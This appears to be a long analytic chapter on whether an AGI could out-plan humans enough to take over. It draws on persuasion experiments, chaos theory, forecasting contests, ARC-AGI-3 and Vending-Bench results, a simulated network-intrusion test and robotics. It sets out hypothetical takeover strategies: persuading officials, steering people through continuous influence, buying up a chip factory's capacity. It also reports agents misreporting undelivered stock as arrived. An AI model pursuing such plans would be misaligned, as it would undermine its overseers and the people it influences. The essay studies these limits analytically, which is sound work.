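Some critics of AI takeover scenarios doubt that an AGI would acquire social skill at all. People develop it over years of dealing with others, and many intelligent people never do. The critics add that Napoleon and Genghis Khan won followers through personal presence and victories, which a system that communicates by text could not easily match.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on the first part of this doubt. The researchers analysed 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people across four experiments. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with one of ten British policy proposals from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with either an AI or a human persuader, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers assigned the persuaders at random and didn't tell participants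 whether theirs was human. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. The researchers measured each persuader's effect against that of a non-political chat.

| Persuaders | Average shift in opinion, in points |
|---|---|
| 132 ordinary people | 4.7 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| 87 of the best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| 56 elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 |
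| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI models, first two experiments | 13.9 |

The debaters had chosen the topics, prepared for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. For the coaching, they spent another eight hours with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their past conversations. The coaching didn't improve their results by a statistically clear margin. No individual human persuader had an estimated effect above the AI average.

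Most of the AI's advantage seems to have come from speed. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers made the AI write short messages at a human pace, its checkable factual claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and it did no better than the coached debaters. Groups that made more claims were generally more persuasive, whether or not the claims were true, and participants were almost entirely unable to tell when a partner was giving them false information. But the slowed AI still made more than twice as many claims as the coached debaters without being more persuasive, so the number of claims can't be the whole explanation.

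In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the same charity increased the average gift by about 7 pence, and the AI increased it by 21.

These results are strong evidence that an AI would not need years of its own social experience to become persuasive, at least by text. The researchers used general-purpose models and only had to give them written instructions. However, those instructions included a finding from earlier experiments that supplying information works best, so the models benefited from feedback that people had already collected.

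The results are much weaker evidence that an AI can understand a particular person. The AI won by knowing a lot about the policy and writing it down fast, which takes general knowledge rather than terrain knowledge. The effects also faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues questioned participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human effect, initially 7.3 points, was indistinguishable from zero. After about four and a half months, neither the AI nor the canvassers detectably affected a new decision about giving.

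The participants were paid volunteers talking to strangers, with at most £1 at stake. None of the persuaders was acting as a negotiator, a politician, or someone the participant already trusted. A minister's private secretary has most of the advantages that the human persuaders lacked. The critics' point about Napoleon also stands, because changing a stranger's opinion of a policy is very different from getting an army to march.

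### From one person to a ministry, a market or an army

Knowing the people in an institution is only part of knowing how it will respond. Of the participants who began by opposing a proposal, 48 per cent supported it after talking to the AI. Suppose an AI had the same success with each of five officials who opposed its plan, and each decided independently. The plan would have about a 46 per cent chance of approval if it needed a majority of the five, but under 3 per cent (0.48 to the power of 5) if any one of them could block it. To estimate its chances, the AI has to know how the institution actually makes decisions, which may differ from the official procedure. Real officials also talk to one another between meetings, so their decisions may not be independent. A shift in opinion that fades within months may not last until the vote.

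The 2016 draft describes a case from Klein in which an expert predicted how Poland would change after it gave up socialism. His forecast, based on inflation, unemployment and foreign exchange, was fairly good. But he expected the government to close unproductive factories quickly, pushing unemployment from under 1 per cent to perhaps 10. Unemployment rose more slowly, probably because the government was less ruthless than it had promised to be. Factories that made a profit overall also kept their loss-making departments open. Sotala notes that people can usually handle only about three factors in such a forecast, while a computer model can handle thousands, and that a forecaster can add the government's caution to the next version. That correction would come too late for the original forecast, though, and Poland's transition would not be repeated. An AI might have predicted the caution from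 the records of other governments, but it would have had more trouble learning about the loss-making departments without access to the factories' accounts.

Markets present a different problem, because prices change as traders act on what they learn. *Expertise*, an online chapter on when to trust experts, explains that stock pickers have a poor record because traders have probably already acted on any public fact that is a useful cue to a share's future price, so the current price reflects it. An AGI that discovered a cue nobody else had noticed could profit from it for a while, but its own purchases would push the price up, and other traders, many with their own AI systems, could copy its trades.

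An army combines most of these difficulties. Kahneman and Klein consider warfare a valid domain, which suggests that an AGI could learn sound tactics from past wars. But how a particular army would respond this month depends on its standing orders, its ammunition stocks and the temperaments of a few commanders, and outsiders can see little of this in peacetime. Personality profiles of the soldiers would be of limited help, because armies drill soldiers to act alike under fire. The generals may also plant false plans for the AGI to find.

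## How far ahead could it predict events?

Even with complete and accurate information about an army, an AGI could not predict exactly how a battle would go. In some systems, which physicists call chaotic, an error too small to measure soon grows large enough to change the outcome. The weather is the usual example. Forecasts for the next few days have improved steadily, but *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) reports that after about ten days, a detailed simulation does worse than looking up what the weather is usually like in that place.

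In a chaotic system the error grows exponentially. If it starts at ε₀ and grows at a rate λ, then after a time t it is about ε₀ × e^(λt). The forecast stops being useful when the error reaches Δ, the largest error the forecaster can tolerate. Solving for the time gives the prediction horizon:

horizon = ln(Δ / ε₀) / λ

The prediction horizon grows with the logarithm of the first measurement's precision, so making that measurement ten times more precise adds the same amount of time, however precise it already was.

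### Twelve bounces of a pinball

AI Impacts works this out for a simplified game of pinball. Three round disks, each with a radius R of 2 cm, stand in a triangle on a flat, frictionless board, with gaps L of 5 cm between them. The player wants the ball to bounce among the disks for as long as possible. The rules are simple geometry, but the disks are curved, so two balls that arrive on slightly different paths bounce off in different directions. If the paths start parallel and a small distance b apart:

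- Difference in the angle at which the balls strike the disk: at least b / R
- Difference in their directions after the bounce: at least 2b / R
- Distance between their paths at the next disk: at least 2b × L / R = 5b

The error therefore grows at least fivefold with each bounce. After 12 bounces, an error of 10⁻¹⁰ metres, about the width of an atom, becomes 2.4 cm (5¹² × 10⁻¹⁰ metres). That is more than the radius of a disk, so a ball that should have hit the centre might miss the disk. The table shows that more precise measurement helps little.

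| Error at the start | Bounces before the error reaches 2 cm |
|---|---|
| 1 millimetre | about 2 |
| 1 thousandth of a millimetre | about 6 |
| 1 millionth of a millimetre | about 10 |
| 1 billionth of a millimetre | about 15 |

Each row is a thousand times more precise than the one above it but extends the prediction by only about four bounces, since ln 1,000 / ln 5 ≈ 4.3.

AI Impacts says no intelligence could ever predict more than 12 bounces of a pinball, because Heisenberg's uncertainty principle prevents anyone from locating the ball more precisely than the width of an atom. That limit on precision seems wrong for something as heavy as a pinball. For an 80-gram ball, the smallest error the principle allows is roughly 10⁻¹⁷ metres, ten million times smaller than an atom. But even that precision would extend the prediction only to about 22 bounces, and the vibration of the atoms in the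 ball and the disks would probably spoil it sooner. The exact limit is therefore uncertain, but the argument that it is low still holds.

Heninger and Johnson conclude that even a mind with unlimited computing power could not do some things well, because its measurements would still be imperfect. Intelligence could still be useful in a chaotic system. A forecaster can say how often it rains in March without knowing whether it will rain on a particular day next March, and a superintelligence might find statistical patterns that people have missed. In the hardest cases, however, the statistics themselves change unpredictably.

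This rules out some takeover stories. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) describes one in which an AI says something that slightly changes its listener's tone of voice in his next conversation. That starts a chain of events too complicated for any human to follow, which ends with tiny factories capable of killing everyone. The plan would almost certainly fail because a small error somewhere along the chain would grow too large.

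It is less clear what chaos implies for more direct attempts to manipulate people. Neurons can behave chaotically, and AI Impacts says that where they do, even a perfect copy of a brain would stop matching the original within about a second. But people keep appointments and hold the same opinions for years, and the AI that out-argued champion debaters did so without simulating anyone's brain.

### Does intelligence matter less over long horizons?

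The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argue more broadly, in work summarised by AI Impacts, that extra intelligence gives a smaller advantage over longer horizons. They reason that detailed prediction is possible over short horizons, so the advantage there is large, but over long horizons the details become unpredictable and everybody has to rely on rules of thumb. As evidence, they cite Swedish data in which doctors, lawyers and economists had higher cognitive ability than mayors, members of parliament and chief executives, whose jobs involve longer horizons. If they are right, an AI running a company might do no better than a human chief executive who used AI advisers for the short-term work.

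AI Impacts agrees that chaos reduces the value of extra intelligence, but doubts that people with narrow AI tools could compete with a superintelligence. Good rules of thumb are hard to find, and people are bad at many things that aren't inherently unpredictable. A simpler explanation for the Swedish data is that voters and company boards choose leaders partly for qualities other than intelligence, such as charisma.

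A small advantage may also be enough if an actor can use it often. A casino can't predict a single spin of the roulette wheel, yet it makes a dependable profit from an edge of a few per cent on each bet. An AGI with a small edge could grow rich by making thousands of small investments. This method would not help it much with a coup, which it could probably attempt only once.

### Planning around what nobody can predict

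The most general objection to the argument from chaos is that it would also rule out human achievements such as landing on the Moon, since people live in a world full of chaotic systems too. To show that an AGI couldn't plan much better than people, someone would have to show that people have already found nearly all the regularities a plan could use. Nobody has shown this, and continued scientific progress suggests that it is false.

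Bostrom's idea of choosing a plan that needs less knowledge also works when chaos prevents prediction. Expert pinball players catch the ball on a flipper, then aim it at a ramp that scores points and returns it to the flippers, so it spends little time in the chaotic part of the board. Similarly, a general who can't forecast next month's storms can store enough food to last through any of them, though this sort of plan usually takes more resources.

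An AGI could also steer a system instead of predicting it far ahead. Suppose the pinball player has a camera accurate to one millimetre and can nudge the ball with the same accuracy after every bounce. The error grows from one millimetre to about five before the next correction, still well under the 2 cm that would make the ball miss. The player could keep the ball among the disks for hundreds of bounces without predicting more than one bounce ahead. Similarly, a double pendulum normally swings chaotically, but engineers can hold it upright by vibrating its support fast enough.

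Steering requires continuous access. If the camera fails, the player loses control of the ball within a few bounces, and an AGI that lost contact with the people it was influencing might lose its influence over them too. An opponent who sees the same ball and can correct it more often could cancel the player's nudges, even if the opponent is much less intelligent. Opponents can also make themselves unpredictable, for example by tossing a coin to decide which road to guard.

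Fast reactions reduce the need for prediction. A commander who takes a day to respond to news has to guess what the enemy will do over the next day, but one who can respond within a minute only has to guess a minute ahead. AI Impacts accepts that an AI could beat people at pinball by reacting faster. Reacting faster would be a large advantage on a computer network, but a much smaller one if the AGI had to act through a ministry that took weeks to carry out its advice.

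These replies greatly weaken the claim that chaos would keep an AGI from outwitting people. They also mean that the AGI could never finish learning about a chaotic system, since it would need new observations for as long as its plan lasted.

### How well do people and AI systems forecast?

Nobody has an equation for the prediction horizon in politics or business, so the best evidence comes from forecasting contests. The psychologist Philip Tetlock ran the best-known ones from 2011 to 2015, with funding from an American intelligence research agency. Thousands of volunteers gave probabilities for events such as elections and military clashes, and Tetlock's team scored them with a measure named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier. For a yes-or-no question, with p as the forecast probability of "yes" and o equal to 1 if the answer was yes and 0 if it was no:

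Brier score = (p − o)² + [(1 − p) − (1 − o)]² = 2(p − o)²

A perfect forecaster scores 0, one who always says 50 per cent scores 0.5, and one who is always certain and always wrong scores 2. The most accurate volunteers, whom Tetlock called *superforecasters*, scored 0.25 in their first year, against 0.37 for the other forecasters. Someone who always gave the correct answer a 65 per cent chance would score about 0.25, and someone who always gave it 57 per cent would score about 0.37.

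A 2015 study by the psychologist Barbara Mellers and colleagues, cited in Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, found that superforecasters predicted events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters did 60 days ahead. Ordinary forecasters were therefore well short of the limit that chaos sets on prediction, and the superforecasters may have been too.

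ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters. Half of its questions are "dataset" questions, which a program generates from records such as share prices, economic statistics and counts of armed clashes. The other half are "market" questions, taken from prediction markets and forecasting platforms, where people bet on events or give probabilities for them. ForecastBench scores each forecast as (p − o)², which is half of Tetlock's formula, so always saying 50 per cent scores 0.25. It also adjusts the results for the difficulty of the questions.

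In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported a score of 0.081 for superforecasters and 0.101 for the best model, GPT-4.5 (lower is better). By July 2026 the difference had almost disappeared, according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters, and Cassi AI ranked above them on market questions. The institute cautions that the results are more consistent with parity than with an AI lead, and that it last collected the superforecasters' predictions in 2024.

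The forecasting platform Metaculus provides a fresher human comparison. Each season it gives the same questions to ten of its best forecasters, called Pros, and to AI systems, called bots. It combines the Pros' forecasts into one and does the same for the ten best bots. For an event that happens, the bots' score is:

100 × ln(bots' probability / Pros' probability)

A score of zero means the two teams did equally well, and a negative score means the Pros did better. The table uses results from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026). The last column converts each average into an example in which the Pros gave the right answer a 70 per cent probability.

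| Season | Bots' average score | Bots' probability if the Pros gave 70% |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | 62.5% |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | 64.0% |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | 58.6% |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | 57.3% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 69.1% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 69.8% |

The differences in the last two seasons could easily be due to luck, but the best individual forecasters are still human. In summer 2026, four of the ten Pros beat every bot, down from nine in the spring.

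The questions in *FutureEval Spring Results* were all about events that would be settled between January and May. Some had yes-or-no answers, such as whether OpenAI would file to sell shares to the public before 15 March. Others required a number, such as the average American petrol price in April, or a choice from a list, such as where March would rank among the warmest on record. The Pros had three days for each question, while the bots had only the last hour and a half.

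In September 2026 an AI for the first time won the Metaculus Cup, an open forecasting contest with a horizon of about four months. AI systems also came second and fifth. Hindustan Times points out that the people who enter the Cup are not necessarily the best forecasters in the world. The winner's developer said he had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on the system, so a new AGI would presumably not need long to become as good.

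Much of the advantage seems to come from doing more research. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), a newsletter essay by a forecaster who works with an AI company, says a language model can do a week of his research in half an hour. One system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic and followed Vatican newsletters for news of the Pope's travels. People often use judgement because they don't have time to look up how often similar events have happened, but an AI can nearly always look this up.

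### Are the AI systems forecasting or copying?

Good Judgment, a company that grew out of Tetlock's project and sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the claim of parity. Its *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters in ForecastBench worked largely alone, although they normally do better in teams, and barely updated their forecasts. It also points out that ForecastBench shows forecasters the current market price for market questions. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices, so the model may have done little more than repeat them.

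*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) compared 527 sets of forecasts with the market price, using an index on which always saying 50 per cent scores 50 and perfect forecasts score 100. Copying the price would score about 71. ForecastBench's own basic models scored 68 when they could see the price and 51.5 when they could not, though they also had no access to news. Of the 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the price. Only Cassi's system, at 76.6, and the superforecasters, at 75.6, seemed to beat it, and their lead disappears after a correction for the number of entries tested.

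An AGI could read market prices too, so it doesn't matter much whether its forecasts of public events are original. But no market has a price for whether a particular general would obey an order that nobody has yet thought of giving. The AGI would have to answer questions like that using its own judgement, which these scores measure least well.

### What the contests don't test

The contests give little evidence about how well an AI could predict events years away. ForecastBench's market questions could have longer horizons, but Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* notes that the questions with known answers are mostly those with the shortest horizons. To avoid the wait, developers can give an AI old news and ask it to "predict" what happened next, then wipe its memory and repeat the test as often as they like. But *AI Forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review of Metaculus's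 research, warns that the answers often leak in through search results or the model's training data, and that models can't reliably pretend not to know something.

Average scores also give little weight to the errors that matter most to a planner. Suppose a plan has a 1 per cent chance of failing and a forecaster says 5 per cent. On ForecastBench's scale, this mistake worsens the score by an average of 0.04², or 0.0016 points, less than a tenth of the difference between GPT-4.5 and the superforecasters. But someone about to risk everything on the plan would care a great deal whether its chance of failing was 1 per cent or 5 per cent.

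Forecasters have been particularly bad at predicting AI progress. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated it every year. An AGI would need this kind of forecast if its plan depended on how soon a rival developer would catch up. The forecasters may just have been unlucky, since the outcomes of most questions about AI progress are correlated. But they usually start from how often something has happened before, which may work badly in a field that changes so fast.

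Planners also need to know what would happen if they acted. Astral Codex Ten distinguishes ordinary forecasts, such as whether a party will win an election, from conditional ones, such as whether the economy will be bad if it wins. About a year before that post, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions, and experts there think AI systems are still worse than top superforecasters. Even a correct conditional forecast may mislead a planner. If voters turn to the opposition because the economy is already bad, an opposition victory will predict a bad economy without causing it.

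The institute is using Freeciv, a strategy game in which players build rival civilisations, to test whether AI systems can predict cause and effect. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what difference it makes. This should show whether the systems understand the question, though a game is much simpler than a real government.

Entrants in the contests also have almost no influence on the events they forecast. An AGI that carried out a large plan would change many of the facts it had based the plan on. It might correctly forecast that a chip factory would have spare capacity in March, then use up that capacity with its own orders. The factory's owner might raise the price or ask who the new customer was, and a rival who noticed the orders might buy up the remaining chips. To predict the result, the AGI would have to forecast how the owner and the rival would react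 and what they would expect it to do next.

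## How quickly do present AI systems learn an unfamiliar environment?

An AGI that used up a factory's spare capacity would have to learn how the owner reacted partway through its plan. Tests of factual recall measure what a system knows when it starts, not how fast it learns afterwards.

Present AI systems can keep a new lesson in their context, in notes or in their weights. The *context window* is the amount of text a model can take into account at once. The model draws on everything in the window as it produces each word, so something it observed a second ago can change what it does next. If a user invents a word and explains it in one sentence, the model can use it correctly immediately. But the model loses the lesson when the conversation ends or the explanation drops out of the window.

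A model can keep information between sessions by writing notes to a file, which a program puts back into the context window at the start of the next session. This works only if the model records the details that matter later. *Compaction*, which replaces the older part of a long conversation with a summary, has the same weakness.

A lesson lasts longest in the weights, which training changes in small steps:

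new weights = old weights − η × gradient of the error on the new examples

The gradient is the direction in which the error rises fastest, and η is a small number that sets the step size. The formula has no term for what the model learned earlier. Each weight helps store many facts, so a step that stores a new fact can damage others. Researchers call this *catastrophic forgetting*. In 2025 Jessy Lin and colleagues trained a model on new facts and retested it on general-knowledge questions. Its score fell by 89 per cent after ordinary training, and by 71 per cent after a popular method that trains only a small number of added weights. When they changed only the few memory slots most specific to the new facts, the score fell by 11 per cent.

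An earlier remedy, published by James Kirkpatrick and colleagues in 2017, adds a penalty to the error that training tries to reduce:

total error = error on the new task + (λ/2) × Σ Fᵢ (wᵢ − wᵢ*)²

Here wᵢ* is a weight's value before the new training, wᵢ is its value now, and Fᵢ estimates how much the old tasks depend on it. λ sets the overall strength of the protection. Training can still move unimportant weights freely, but fewer of them remain as the number of tasks grows.

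Major products still seem to rely mainly on context and notes. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), ChatGPT and the coding system Codex keep a model's earlier reasoning and summarise conversations that grow too long. Neither step changes the model's weights. *Physical AI* (2026), a monograph from Shanghai AI Laboratory, lists continual improvement among the current challenges for systems that act in the physical world. A model that solves a hard problem today will therefore usually have no memory of it tomorrow, unless somebody saved its notes.

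Copying makes up for some of this, because one copy can pass its notes to all the others in seconds. Bedi (2026) reports in *100% on the ARC-AGI-3 public set* that an agent using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 won all 183 levels of 25 puzzle games. Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash then scored 96 out of 100 using manuals the first agent had written. This is a software company's account of its own product. A manual for one game also doesn't teach an agent how to explore another, though much knowledge of terrain is just as specific to one place.

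### Games without instructions

The games come from ARC-AGI-3, the best-known test of how efficiently a system learns something new. The ARC Prize Foundation, co-founded by the same François Chollet who argued against runaway self-improvement, released it in March 2026. Its paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), describes 135 games played on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares. The player has up to five keys, a click and an undo button, but gets no instructions and has to work out even the goal. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, so stored facts help little. The first level of each game is a tutorial, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

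Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation considered only games that at least two of them completed. When the foundation says that humans can solve 100 per cent of the games, it therefore means that some people solved each game, not that everybody did. OpenAI estimates that the average tester would have scored 48 per cent on the public games.

The score depends on the number of actions. If a good human player needs h actions to finish a level and the AI needs a, then:

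level score = (h / a)²

The foundation caps this score at slightly more than 100 per cent. An AI that takes 20 actions where the human took 10 scores 25 per cent, and one that takes 100 would score 1 per cent. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first contributes 1/15 of the total and the last 5/15, so an AI that finishes only three levels can't score above 40 per cent. The test also stops a model once it has used five times as many actions as the human.

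Only actions that affect the game count toward the score, and the AI can think for any length of time between them. This makes the score unusually relevant to the knowledge gap. The AI has to wait for the environment to respond to each action, so the number of actions determines the serial time.

The best score at launch, as revised in April, was 0.50 per cent, from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. A model would get the same score by clearing only the first level of every five-level game, using about 3.7 times as many actions as a person.

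ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reviews 160 replays of the two models. In one game, Opus 4.7 identified by its fourth move that one key turned a bucket, and by its sixth that another poured or dipped paint, but it never combined the two findings. In another, it cleared the first level in 37 actions under the false theory that a click teleported its character. That level happened to be solvable despite the error, but the next required pushing objects and matching shapes, and Opus kept to its theory until the end. GPT-5.5 produced more explanations, some correct, but kept switching its guess about which familiar game it was playing.

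Part of the difficulty may have been visual. *DiG-bench* (2026), a separate test of discovery in games, includes an experiment with text versions of five public ARC-AGI-3 games. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had scored 0.40 per cent on the official test, cleared every level. The text versions couldn't reproduce essentially spatial puzzles, so they may have been easier in other ways too. The foundation doubts that seeing the screen was the problem. With software written by researchers at Duke University, Opus 4.6's score rose from 0 to 97 per cent on a variant of one game but stayed at 0 on another.

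### Why GPT-6 Astra has two scores

A *harness* is the software that shows the game to the model and carries out its moves. In July 2026 OpenAI argued that the official harness understated what its models could do. The harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. It also dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. One screen has 4,096 squares, so at one character per square the record could hold at most about 42 screens.

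When OpenAI kept the model's reasoning and used summaries instead of deletions, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent. OpenAI was testing its own product on the easier games, but it is plausible that losing its reasoning had slowed the model's learning, since a person who immediately forgot the reason for each move would also learn slowly. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that a standard setup without company-specific settings keeps comparisons fair.

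ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of result. Its Standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning and uses compaction. The table shows GPT-6 Astra's results on the semi-private games, as reported in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
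|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 34 points higher with no reasoning in the adapter than with maximum reasoning in the Standard harness, so extra reasoning didn't make up for the memory lost in the Standard harness. On the Standard harness, Astra scored lower with a little reasoning than with none, possibly because a model with its private reasoning switched off does more of its thinking in its visible reply, which the harness keeps.

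Many news reports compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent, but those scores came from different harnesses. On the Standard harness alone, the score rose from 7.8 to 62.7 per cent in about two months, which is still remarkable.

At its maximum setting in the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. It recorded each game's rules in a compact, algebra-like notation of its own. When the testers let it run code in a different harness, it wrote a small program to compare its predictions with what happened on the screen in a maze with moving guards. Opus 4.7 had not made a habit of checking its predictions against results.

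Other developers soon caught up. ARC Prize's *Results* lists scores of 97.7 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2, 99.1 for Gemini 4 Carbon and 100 for GPT-6.2, all in November 2026. The list doesn't name a harness, but its figure for GPT-6 matches the adapter result, so these scores should probably be compared with the 99.9 rather than the 62.7.

The same list suggests that learning by acting is partly a separate skill. On ARC-AGI-2, an older test of finding the rule behind a few worked examples, Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 83.9 per cent and Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small 81.7. On ARC-AGI-3 they scored 72.4 and 2.6. Inkling could find a rule in examples it was given, but apparently not when it had to choose its own experiments. Differences in memory settings could account for some of the gap.

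A high score may also reflect practice on similar games. The foundation believes that developers had trained their models, deliberately or not, on puzzles like those in ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2. It cites a version of Gemini 3 that used the tests' colour code even though the prompt didn't include it. The private games in ARC-AGI-3 were designed to differ from the public ones, which makes such practice less useful but doesn't rule it out.

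ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is an AGI and notes that the ARC-AGI-3 games have fixed rules and definite endings. Despite its perfect score on ARC-AGI-3, Astra still seems to have trouble with long tasks. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) relays users' complaints that it repeats steps in loops and interrupts long jobs to ask strange questions.

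### Running a shop

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, built Vending-Bench to see whether a model can run a business over a long period. In the original version, from February 2025, the model starts with $500, pays a daily fee of $2, orders stock by email and sets the prices in a simulated vending machine. Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with about $2,200 on average, compared with $844 for the one human who tried it, but some of its runs failed badly. Typically, a model treated a delivery as having arrived when it hadn't, then made further errors based on that mistake. In one run, the model treated its business as closed and tried to report the continuing daily fee to the FBI as a crime. These failures did not coincide with the context window filling up, so a larger window alone would not have prevented them.

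A later version lasts a simulated year. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 finished it with an average of about $8,000, by far the best result up to then. However, Andon Labs estimated that a good strategy could earn more than $60,000.

Anthropic and Andon Labs also tested Claude Sonnet 3.7 in a real shop. In Project Vend, it ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month in spring 2025. It could search the web, message customers, keep notes and change prices, while people did the physical work. It began with about $1,000 and ended with less than $800. It sold metal cubes below cost and did not take an offer of $100 for drinks that cost about $15. When an employee pointed out that a staff discount made little sense if nearly all the customers were staff, it agreed and announced that it would stop offering discounts, but it resumed them within days.

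The second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, went much better. With newer models and better tools for tracking stock and costs, the business had few loss-making weeks. One of the most useful changes was making the AI follow procedures, such as checking prices and delivery times before it promised anything. But the mistakes were studied and the procedures written mostly by people, so some of the learning was theirs rather than the AI's.

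A shop is also harder to learn from than a game, even for a perfect reasoner. Suppose a machine sells ten drinks a day on average, with the ordinary random variation of such counts, which has a variance of about ten. The rule of thumb for clinical trials, n ≈ 16/d², works here too. To detect that a higher price has cut sales by one drink a day, the owner needs:

n ≈ 16 × 10 / 1² = 160 days at each price

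A drop in sales of five drinks a day would be detectable in about a week. A shopkeeper can therefore learn quickly that a price is disastrous, but learning that it is slightly too high takes longer unless there are many similar machines to compare.

### Finding a way through a network

An unfamiliar computer network is more like a game, because a computer responds within seconds and usually shows whether a request worked. The UK's AI Security Institute tests models on a simulated company network, where they start with very limited access and have to discover which machines exist and how they are connected. The full route has 32 steps. In 2024 leading models completed only the first few on average, but in April 2026 the institute reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had finished the route in three of ten attempts. However, the simulation had no active defenders, who in a real network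 could notice the exploration and stop it.

### Learning physical work

Robots now work much better in places they haven't seen before. In 2025 the company Physical Intelligence trained a model on data from about 100 environments and had it tidy kitchens and bedrooms in new homes. It did nearly as well as a version trained in the test homes. Later that year the company had robots learn from their own attempts and from human corrections. On some of its hardest tasks, this more than doubled the work done per hour and roughly halved the failures.

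General-purpose models need to improve much more. Laurente-Ticong's *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* describes a test, published by Artificial Analysis in November 2026, that puts language models in charge of a simulated humanoid robot. Each model writes code to move the robot, while separate software keeps it balanced. The model gets five practice runs per task and may save instructions for itself before it faces scenes with different layouts and lighting.

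GPT-6.2 Astra came first with 71 points out of 100, and completed 61 of its 100 attempts. GPT-6 Astra, which had played the puzzle games almost perfectly, scored only 46. All nine models could steer the robot around packages in a warehouse, but none got any laundry into the washing machine, and in 90 dishwasher trials they placed a total of five dishes. Grasping was the main problem, and the robot managed to shelve boxes only by pressing them between its palms. In a separate trial, seven of the nine models broke a dish despite having information that it was fragile.

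Better control software can improve results without any change to the model. Robocurve, another project described by Laurente-Ticong, had Astra use real robotic arms to stand three bottles upright. New tools let it adjust the arms' speed and send several commands at once, instead of waiting for a response after each. Successes rose from five in ten to ten in ten, and the median time fell from 16.6 minutes to 4. The exact success rates are uncertain with so few attempts, but if both versions had been equally good, there would have been less than a 2 per cent chance that all five failures came from the old one.

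### How feedback explains the differences

The table sets the three main settings side by side.

| Setting | When does feedback come? | How clear is it? | Can the system try again? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzle games | At once | Very clear, because the rules are fixed | Yes, often with an undo button |
| Shops | After days or weeks | Poor, because sales vary by chance and customers may mislead | Only on another day, with different customers |
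| Physical work | Within seconds | Good where sensors detect the error, poor for touch | Usually, unless something has broken |

A robot detects within seconds that it has dropped a plate but still does worse than the shopkeeper, so the speed of feedback alone doesn't explain the results. The robot may be unable to determine why the plate slipped, because a head-mounted camera records little about pressure or friction. Robot models also start with less relevant knowledge, because people have written far more about running shops than about how hard to squeeze a plate.

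Learning from fewer actions, as Astra does, is most useful where feedback is slow. The engine behind the ARC games can run a thousand frames a second, so a hundred moves can take almost no time beyond the system's thinking. But if a shopkeeper can judge a new supplier only when a weekly delivery arrives, a hundred lessons in sequence take almost two years. A system that needed half as many lessons would still take nearly a year.

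## How could it tell whether its beliefs are true?

After a year of weekly deliveries, a shopkeeper may have several false beliefs, perhaps because a supplier lied about its costs. More information does not always expose such errors. Suppose the general without a map starts with even odds that a bridge is intact, and that a scout is four times as likely to report it intact when it is as when it isn't. By Bayes's rule, one such report raises the probability to 80 per cent. Five such reports, from scouts who each went to look, would raise it to 99.9 per cent. But if four of the scouts only asked the first, the probability stays at 80 per cent, because their reports add no new evidence.

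An AGI reading the public record would often find the same claim repeated by sources that aren't independent. Many news sites rewrite the same agency report, and other pages then cite those sites, so a thousand pages may depend on one witness's account. The AGI could trace claims to their origin much faster than a person could, but copied text doesn't always name its source.

Opponents can also make sources agree on purpose. In 1944 German intelligence had evidence from radio traffic and several agents of a large army in south-east England. The Allies had invented the army and broadcast the radio traffic, and British officers controlled the agents. The Germans kept strong forces near Calais for weeks after the landings in Normandy. More agents under British control would only have made them more confident. An AGI might do better by comparing reports with evidence that is hard to fake, such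 as satellite images and electricity use, provided the opponent had not expected it to look there.

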